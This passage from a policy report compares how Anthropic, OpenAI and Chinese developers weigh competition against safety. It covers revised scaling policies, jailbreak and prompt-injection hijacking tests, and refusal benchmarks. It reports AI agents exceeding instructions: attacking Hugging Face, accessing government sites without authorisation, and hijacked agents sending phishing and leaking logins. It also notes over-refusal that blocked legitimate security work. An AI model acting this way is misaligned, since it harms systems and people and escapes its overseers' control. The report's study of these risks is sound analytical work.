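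Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

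| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
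| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment is close to the leader's strategy in the Oxford model, which is to slow down for safety only as far as its lead allows. But the table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, even if its other competitors are careful.

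Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and the first two commitments require clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

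### Changes since February

Anthropic has kept the three situations in later versions. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In version 3.2, later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

The most important later change may be to the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when the commitments to delay apply. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if automation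 merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets the definition.

In the same version, Anthropic narrowed guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. It also agreed to disclose every redaction in the public version.

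In its Roadmap, Anthropic planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, based on a comparison it ran itself.

### Critics and defenders

Many people had treated the promise to pause as binding. Under a LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the new version, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever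 believed in the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had pushed for it for about a year, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise, but points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy if others did not make similar commitments. He told the commenters that there was probably some truth in the complaint about career decisions, but that he had seen few specific examples.

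Karnofsky makes four main arguments for the change:

- Some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, not a warning.
- The old rule gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced it to slow down or stop. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure.
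- The safeguards for the highest levels were out of reach. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", while Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds within two years.
- Developers may spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He thinks a pause on such evidence would look like crying wolf.

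The last argument is the hardest to answer because it applies even if rivals are willing to listen. But it also weakens the case for relying on Risk Reports, since a report based on ambiguous evidence is unlikely to alarm anyone either. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted others to act, and that a company reporting high risk while defending a release would not get the same reaction.

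Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would have abandoned when it became hard to keep, and they note that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction, with Amodei proposing federal law.

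Anthropic's leaders give different accounts of how much competition mattered. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky gives flaws in the policy's design as the main reason. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: ambiguous evidence of risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

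In the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its contract, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The ultimatum concerned a separate dispute and probably didn't cause the rewrite, because Karnofsky had worked on it for a year.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

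OpenAI had put its own exception in its main text ten months earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, of April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Another developer might build or release such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that field, provided that it:

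- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The last condition offers little protection against the most likely trigger, an open-weight model with removable safeguards, because almost any restriction on OpenAI's own models would be more protective. Protection therefore depends mainly on the condition about overall risk. If criminals can already download a capable hacking model, OpenAI could argue that slightly loosening the restrictions on its own adds little danger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 might one day support such an argument, although government testers found it far behind American models at hacking.

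Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it does not invoke the clause. In judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its internal safety group considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Google DeepMind and Meta published comparable language in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta tied its highest risk level to whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so if a rival had an equally dangerous model, Meta could give its own a lower rating. In early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

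OpenAI's clause may not last in its 2025 form. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It had promised to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, and in August it reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level in hacking. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

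### Less time for testing

Evidence that American developers have shortened their safety tests is thinner than the evidence about their written rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. The framework it published that month partly supports the report. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes OpenAI as relying more on automated tests to keep up with faster product development. Automated tests can be quick without being worse, so this change alone does not prove that testing weakened.

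In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the interval between full rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) also lists a change from 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, that reduced the range of insiders its security had to withstand. The company argued that theft by employees mattered little to the dangers in question. The change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force, but Anthropic did not mention competitors.

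### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's actions are the clearest evidence that competition does not always override safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models, which required about 20% extra compute, according to Constantin. In September it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

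About a week later, on 28 September, OpenAI announced it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

OpenAI made some of the changes permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, having teams of its strongest models try to break out of their confinement, and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company acknowledges the new requirements slow its releases.

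These decisions had competitive drawbacks. At the rate implied by ChinaTalk's figures, a little over three months of progress per doubling of compute, a 20% overhead on all of OpenAI's computing would delay it by slightly less than a month. That is small compared with the lead over China but a sizeable part of the gap between leading American companies. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its training pause also put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in stressing this disadvantage because it is campaigning for common standards.

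Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI's pause only partly contradicts this. Embarrassing incidents prompted it more than a written threshold did, and the delay to Astra came the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington. OpenAI's rivals were also talking about slowing down, so caution carried less competitive risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that month that no competitive pressure could justify recklessness, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*.

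Anthropic has since shown similar restraint. Besides delaying its next training run, it paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both companies were more cautious in the autumn of 2026 than their written rules would suggest.

### Which rivals?

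Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's competitor clause names China or any company. Anthropic refers to "competitors" and other developers, and OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer". Karnofsky declined to identify the companies he thought would exploit a pause.

Kaplan's phrase about competitors "blazing ahead" best fits American companies, which are Anthropic's closest rivals. It could hardly refer to developers that were half a year behind. Even without Chinese AI, Anthropic would have had OpenAI and Google to worry about, and the same argument for dropping its promise.

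Foreign rivals did influence the decision indirectly. The security measures that Anthropic considered impossible to achieve alone are mainly a defence against foreign states' hackers, so China matters here more as a possible thief than as a competitor. Anthropic also blamed a shift in American policy from safety towards competitiveness, which warnings about China had helped to cause.

Competition from China could have a more direct effect if American companies agreed to slow down together. Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals' precautions applies only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk. A careless Chinese developer could therefore release Anthropic from the commitment even if every American company kept to the agreement. Anthropic has not defined "soon", so it would have to decide whether to count a developer six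 or seven months behind.

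## Safety testing and safeguards in Chinese models

American companies have a reason to care how well Chinese developers protect their models, because their own precautions depend partly on those of their rivals. In its misuse tests, CAISI asks a model for help with something harmful and records whether it complies. Some of these requests include a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. In its agent security tests, CAISI gives a model an ordinary job, such as handling someone's email, and plants an attacker's instructions in the material the model reads to see whether the attacker can hijack it by getting it to follow them.

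### DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. The most secure of the three was R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Agents running on it were still 12 times as likely, on average, as agents on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

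R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI added a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article that urges Washington to degrade China's AI industry.

CAISI's parent department had an interest in this result, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, ranked the models similarly. Its monitoring project estimates the risk from leading models in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in all four fields over a year, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen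 and MiniMax models rose early in the period and then fell.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed when it assessed the model in July 2026. It ran these tests:

| Test | Design | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, public attacks | The best of 31 known attacks for each of four attacker goals and three routes (email, calendar, documents) | Never hijacked |
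| Hijacking, tailored attacks | Automated search for attacks, with one goal and one route, run five times | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building working attacks | Ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each | No refusals |
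| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so they were of little use to an attacker. This is a clear improvement on R1-0528, although CAISI tested the two models differently and they come from different companies.

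The hacking tasks that gave seemingly contradictory results were worded differently. CAISI wrote the 30 requests with an explicit malicious purpose. The task of building a working attack on a browser had no stated malicious purpose, and security staff do the same work to test their own defences. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what someone could do with the answer.

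SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a starker result when it tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such strictness also blocks defenders along with attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate how much permissive models help defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

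UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. They did not compare its refusals with those of American models, which they tested without outer safeguards. K3 had a low success rate on the simulated company network, so its help to an attacker would have been unreliable.

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models' training and how much from filters, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters but tested the American models with their public filters switched on. These conditions match what users get when they download GLM-5.2 or use the American models. Z.ai's own online service may block more than the downloaded model does.

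### Why nobody can lock an open-weight model

Developers protect a model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running filters on their own servers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusals but not the filters. They can also change the weights, which store the refusals along with everything else the model has learned, and no password or licence can prevent this.

This is equally true of American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama, and of those from the French company Mistral. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight models and the rules for them in several countries, notes the problem for open-weight models in general and finds large differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions. CAISI's misuse results cover only what users can do by prompting a model, and CAISI treats them as a lower bound because users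 can also alter the weights.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for every customer at once.

Two kinds of protection last better than refusals after people download a model. The first is resistance to hijacking, which the person running the model has no reason to remove because it benefits them. GLM-5.2's good results on resisting hijacking therefore matter more than its refusals. Second, a developer can keep a dangerous skill out of the model.

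In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from its training data and reinforcement learning exercises. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still scored higher than its predecessor.

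Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Government testers had found K3 far behind the best American models, so K3's successor could probably have met that aim without any filtering, and Moonshot went further than its own standard required.

### What Chinese models do refuse

Chinese models refuse some requests more often than American ones. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, includes a set of requests that a model should refuse, some specific to a region and some harmful anywhere. Chinese models refused 94.7 to 99.7% of these, and American models refused 39.5 to 50.4%. Every model answered nearly all the legitimate questions, so the Chinese models were not refusing everything.

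The ranking changed when the testers tried to bypass the models' safeguards. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on that part and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70%. So a model that refuses almost every plainly worded request can still be easy to trick into complying.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far political content drives refusals. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, grouped in threes that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Chinese models refused the Chinese version substantially more often. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. Similarly, research on Chinese internet censorship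 has found that criticism often stays online but calls for collective action do not.

The evidence from the broader comparison is much weaker. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 17 give a difference at least that large. The difference also disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded.

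Political training may also affect a model's other work, such as coding. According to Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Communist Party considers sensitive.

In China, "safe" often refers to the kind of content a model avoids. Huawei and Zhejiang University built DeepSeek-R1-Safe to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. They reported that it blocked nearly all of 14 common threats but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). Its scores on general ability stayed within 1% of the original R1's.

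### Grades, promises and published results

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators for its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

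| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
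| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The highest-scoring Chinese company has a third of Anthropic's score, but xAI and Mistral score in the same range as the Chinese companies. Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Meta on current harms, which covers benchmark results, privacy and incident handling, but both fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers.

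The Index relies on public documents and a questionnaire, so a developer that tests its models privately and publishes nothing gets a poor grade. It also gives credit for answering the questionnaire, which Z.ai did but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to Chinese regulation, and called the companies' reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

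None of the three Chinese companies in the Index had published a frontier safety policy, but seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to China Daily. DeepSeek was among the companies missing from a second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Some Chinese companies had also signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. None of these signatories had fulfilled them by autumn 2025, but neither had many companies elsewhere.

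Published test results are just as sparse. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any results for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it published scores on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their strongest hacking models and require organisations to register. Z.ai's delay gave defenders a head start, but the company could not choose who used the weights after it published them.

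### Chinese rules, standards and research

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Developers must also register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator has reviewed models by asking them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

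Officials have paid more attention to catastrophic risks since 2025:

- In September 2025 China issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out categories of risk and countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in a related standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.
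- In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The article appears in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, so it asks little of companies.
- In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry, CAICT, added frontier risks to the benchmark it uses to test models, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. It has also invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.
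- In September 2026 version 3.0 of the framework followed, and the AI regulator flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the third version of the framework and has set up a working group on AI safety. It has proposed eight standards for AI agents and wants six within one to two years. These mostly concern data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260's report also recommends limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to step in.

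The most developed Chinese plan for frontier risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in 2025. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its development and use must stop. The framework resembles the if-then commitments in American companies' policies, but the laboratory does not make the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot and cannot stop their release. The laboratory's tests include hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line in the first round.

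Beijing has so far accepted the open release of model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and notes that open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may introduce different rules for different tiers of model. In October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Concordia AI does not expect these controls to end open-weight releases.

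Chinese safety research has grown much faster than safety rules. Chinese authors had 812 papers on responsible AI at selected major conferences in 2025, compared with 394 for American authors, according to CIW, which cites Stanford HAI. The United States led 788 to 322 in 2024 and still leads over the period since 2019. "Responsible AI" includes bias, interpretability and governance as well as alignment, so the count does not measure the work on any particular model's safeguards. The American total also halved in one year, which suggests that the choice of conferences affects the count.

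Russia's AI law focuses even more on content. It makes official status depend on a values test, and the conditions Pepeliaev Group lists include no test for dangerous abilities.

### Why the safeguards are weaker

Chinese developers have fewer staff and chips than American ones, which could limit their safety work. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that almost every AI researcher its writers met in China complained of too little compute. Monitoring takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI needed 20% extra for it. These shortages could therefore explain why a Chinese company runs fewer filters on its own service.

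A lack of resources is a poor explanation for a model that helps with hacking when asked. Chinese developers have trained their models to refuse political requests, so they know how to train refusals and can afford to. Huawei and Zhejiang University made R1 stricter with almost no loss of ability. Wealth does not predict safety grades well either. Alibaba scored the same as the much smaller Z.ai, and xAI, which runs one of the world's largest data centres, failed.

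The pressure to catch up fits the grades better. In the Oxford race model, the trailing team gains most from cutting corners, and in the Index, companies at the frontier have the best grades and those behind it the worst, wherever they are based. But leading companies are also older, richer and under closer scrutiny, which could also account for their grades. In the autumn of 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot became more careful just as the gap to American models was growing, which is evidence against a simple version of the catch-up explanation. Other pressures may have outweighed the race. Washington had threatened sanctions over distillation, and Beijing published its draft export controls a week before Moonshot announced the limits on K3.1 Pro.

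The open-weight business model could weaken safeguards in another way. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that openness is among the main things organisations consider when choosing a model. Chinese developers therefore have a commercial reason to release their weights, and once they do, they have less reason to spend money on refusals that users can remove. GLM-5.2 shows that an open-weight developer can still do better than its peers. An American open-weight model would be the best comparison. CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation, but NIST's summary gives a single figure for all the American models.

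Rules on political content most likely explain the political refusals, although Liu and colleagues caution that their experiment cannot prove this. A model's country of origin also affects its training data and its developers' choices. The rules explain much less about weak safeguards against hacking and biology requests, because they don't prevent a developer from blocking dangerous requests as well. American companies mostly built their filters under their own policies, so a lack of regulation does not make weak safeguards inevitable.

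The evidence suggests that a lack of skill or money is not the main cause. It cannot separate the effect of pressure to catch up from that of the open-weight business model, because China's best-known developers are both behind the frontier and committed to open weights. Testing ByteDance's Doubao, which trails American models but has private weights, would help separate the two. However, the Future of Life Institute does not grade ByteDance, and CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards only with those of American models and other Chinese open-weight models.
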